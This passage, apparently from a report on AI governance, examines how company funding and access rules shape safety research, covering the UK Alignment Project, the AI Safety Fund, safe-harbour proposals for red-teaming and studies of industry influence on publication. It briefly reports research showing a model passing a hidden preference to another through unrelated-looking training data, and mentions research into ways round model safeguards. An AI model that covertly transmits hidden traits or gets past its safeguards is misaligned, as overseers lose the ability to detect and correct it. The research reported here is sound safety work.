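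Voluntary schemes can also postpone stricter laws by absorbing people who would otherwise have campaigned for them. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into tests and conditional promises, and thought that direct limits on training would have been a better cause. Others disputed the estimate. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political appetite for such limits, so campaigning for them might have achieved nothing. Another participant, who had defended the voluntary policies from the start, said that they had always depended on becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

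That last judgement was too pessimistic about disclosure laws, because New York's and Illinois's acts will soon join California's. It has been more accurate about laws that would make a developer stop. American states have mostly required what the leading companies were already doing, such as publishing a framework and reporting on new models. Illinois's audits go further, but the first are not due until 2028. In Europe, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, a power that no voluntary agreement has given any government, but it has not yet used it against a frontier developer.

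## Research partnerships and company money in academic work

Laws that require developers to test for dangerous capabilities depend on someone knowing how to run the tests. Universities and non-profits do part of the research on testing methods, often with money or models from the companies they study. Their findings can change what people know about AI, but developers don't have to act on them.

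### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend and keeping them under human control. By the time it announced its first 60 grants, the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the fund, alongside charities, investors and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The UK government said at the launch that this support would include up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon.

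Researchers in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and assigned its own researchers to help those applicants improve their proposals. A panel that excluded those researchers then reviewed the proposals, and a selection board made the final choice. The grants averaged about £450,000.

However, each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. A company could therefore decline to fund a proposal that criticised it, although another backer might still pay for it. Critics would have no such alternative in a fund backed by a single company.

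Publication rules also depend on the funder. In response to applicants who asked whether they would need approval to publish, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that any restrictions would vary with the funding source and the type of project, and advises researchers to check with the funder before releasing results. Researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it. The British government uses standard grant terms, while other funders may set their own, so one grantee may be freer to publish than another.

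Some people involved have more than one role. The UK AI Security Institute lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter among the experts who guide the project's research focus. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the grants, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Neither tie shows that anyone chose a project improperly. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment.

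City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued that heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about the project's independence. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said the company was contributing because the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

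No developer is known to have adopted a result from the project yet. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. Projects last a year by default, so many grantees will soon need other funding. Academics who hope for a company grant next have some of the same reasons to be tactful towards companies as evaluators who hope to be invited back.

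### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is smaller and closer to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropists, and together they put in just over $10 million. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for research on biological risks, stated that the fund was independent of its backers and that criticising them would not rule out a grant. The fund repeated this a month later in its RFP on AI agents.

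Meridian, which managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund's promise of independence is harder to believe without a separate manager, although the Forum may well treat critics fairly.

In its first round of grants, in 2024, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers itself and promised to make their results public. It paid only for research on deployed models (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*), which excluded models used only inside companies.

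The second round of AI Safety Fund grants drew more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names eleven recipients, only four of them universities, who shared more than $5 million. Three others, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, were working with Anthropic or OpenAI as evaluators by the autumn of 2026. The companies had helped pay for earlier research by organisations that now assess them.

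The fund's calls favoured open publication but let researchers propose limits if a result could cause harm. The Forum has stricter terms for a laboratory trial it is funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. In the trial, novices attempt a biological procedure with help from either an AI model or only the internet. A board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results and decide whether and when to release them. This restricts publication, but the board is independent of the companies, which have more to lose from an embarrassing result.

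The fund also helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which developers have adopted. Its 322 questions, some with photographs and microscope images, cover how to solve practical problems in experiments with viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says that safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's results on it in its May 2025 safety report, and xAI, which did not help found the fund, names it in its safety framework. Both companies learn more about their models from the test, but each decides for itself what to do about a high score.

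### Grants and fellowships from a single company

A company that is the sole funder of research can choose both the subject and the researchers. In December 2023 OpenAI, with support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It also offered graduate students fellowships worth $150,000 each. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team behind the programme. The grants gave recipients no say over whether OpenAI continued its own research, though they could carry on with theirs.

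Anthropic runs a fellowship programme in which its own researchers mentor the fellows, so the company can influence a project from the start, even without a formal veto over publication. Fellows can still produce findings that are unwelcome to the company. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, some of them Anthropic fellows, showed that a model can pass on a hidden preference to another model through training data that looks unrelated, such as lists of numbers. This raises a concern for any developer, including Anthropic, that trains new models on the output of old ones.

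### Studying a model without permission

Academics can also study a model through an ordinary customer account, but this may break the company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into many of the most sensitive flaws, such as ways round a model's safeguards. It also reported that people had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its software plagiarised existing images.

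The fear of losing an account can influence research, much as a grant can. Longpre and colleagues warned that researchers might study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones, or share findings only with close contacts. Their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it can't show how common this was. It also left out anyone the rules had deterred from starting such research.

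Some companies offered approved researchers free credits or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues considered these programmes a poor substitute for independent access because the companies chose the participants, often ignored unsuccessful applicants and seemed to favour people with connections. They proposed two promises that any developer could make:

- a legal safe harbour, under which the company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws (usually by telling the company first and keeping the details confidential for about 90 days);
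- a technical safe harbour, under which the company would try not to suspend accounts for such research, and would restore any that it suspended by mistake.

They also wanted universities or non-profits to help decide who gets access, so that companies could not admit only friendly researchers. They objected that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

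One worry is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues replied that the protection would depend on what people did, and anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules would lose it. Because a company's promise would not prevent a criminal prosecution, they also asked governments for clear guidelines.

OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though it left the exact scope unclear. This is good evidence that academics changed a developer's conduct, because OpenAI was responding to a specific request. The change required very little of OpenAI and is closest to a repair (level two) on the scale of constraint, although OpenAI repaired its terms rather than a model.

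The change had not spread far a year later, when Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which helps organisations receive reports of security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to CyberScoop, it builds on the US Department of Justice's 2022 decision to stop charging security researchers who act in good faith. The standard protects researchers only when they study the systems of a company that has adopted it.

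### What companies and universities publish

Concern about company influence predates these funds. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined the records of computer science professors at four leading universities and found that most AI researchers whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies.

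*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) measured how far resources had shifted to industry. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Academics who wanted to study the most capable models therefore increasingly had to study models built by companies.

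In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compare what companies and universities write about. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities, and used an AI model to pick out the 1,178 on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they split the credit among those institutions.

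They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words about risks that arise once people are using a product. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with these subjects. The table gives rates, calculated from the study's counts, for six of the eight subjects.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
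| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks. Their figures support this for medicine and misinformation, but universities wrote about persuasion and flattery almost as rarely as companies did. Companies published about twice as often as universities on invented facts and coding errors, perhaps because fixing these makes a product easier to sell. Overall, 16% of company papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers.

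Some of these counts are tiny. For example, the companies' rate for persuasion and flattery represents only six papers. A keyword search would also miss any paper on manipulation that used none of the chosen words.

Companies have more influence than you would expect from the number of papers they publish. The average company paper received 78 citations, and the average university paper received 22. Company work on alignment and testing attracted the most attention, whereas research on bias was much more prominent at universities. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for this difference, along with a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. Counting papers cannot show how much either contributed, and a researcher who thinks a catastrophe fairly likely would not regard that philosophy as a bias.

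The study also sorts authors by where they work, regardless of who paid for the research. A Stanford professor with an OpenAI grant counts as a university author. The comparison therefore shows how company and university research differ, but does not isolate the effect of company money on academics.

### Why a funding link proves so little

Strauss and colleagues thank the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for its support. The same foundation helped Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pay for the AI Safety Fund. Despite this indirect link to the companies, the paper is highly critical of them.

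Company funding can be strongly correlated with favorable opinions of the company even if the money changes no one's mind. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers think a company's safeguards are adequate and 40 do not. The company funds 20 of the first group and five of the second, and all of them keep their opinions. Now 80% of the funded researchers think the safeguards are adequate, compared with 53% of the rest.

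The company would still have influenced the field, even though nobody had written anything dishonest. If the funding lets each recipient write two papers a year while other researchers write one, the share of favourable papers will rise from 60% to 64%. A larger grant programme, or one that lasted for years and trained the next generation of researchers, could tilt the literature much further.

Researchers could study whether funding changes conclusions by following the same people before and after a grant, or by comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, but so few of these are near the cutoff that a comparison could detect only a large effect. If researchers published their questions and methods before they had results, it would also be easier to see whether a funder had influenced their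 conclusions.

### What company money makes possible

The best argument for company money is that much of the relevant research would not happen without it. Few universities can afford to run large experiments on current models, and tests of obsolete ones may have little relevance to the products people use. SecureBio's virology test gave developers and regulators a shared way to measure one danger. Companies also know which problems they are struggling with, so they may help academics choose work that somebody will use.

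The opposing argument is that some questions go unfunded. The AI Safety Fund's second round covered biology, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, which are serious subjects, but none of the eleven project titles mentions addiction, persuasion or how companies make decisions about safety. Access also affects what gets studied. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues thought most independent testing concentrated on Meta's models, which researchers could download, and OpenAI's, which were popular and had rules that OpenAI often enforced loosely. Other companies received less scrutiny, whether or not their models were safer.

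Government and charity funding would let academics study a wider range of subjects, but it would not give them access to the records companies keep of how people use their products and what goes wrong. Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access for high-risk uses of AI. Approved academics would get limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could subpoena records. Developers could offer the first two levels voluntarily, but only a subpoena would compel a company that refused.
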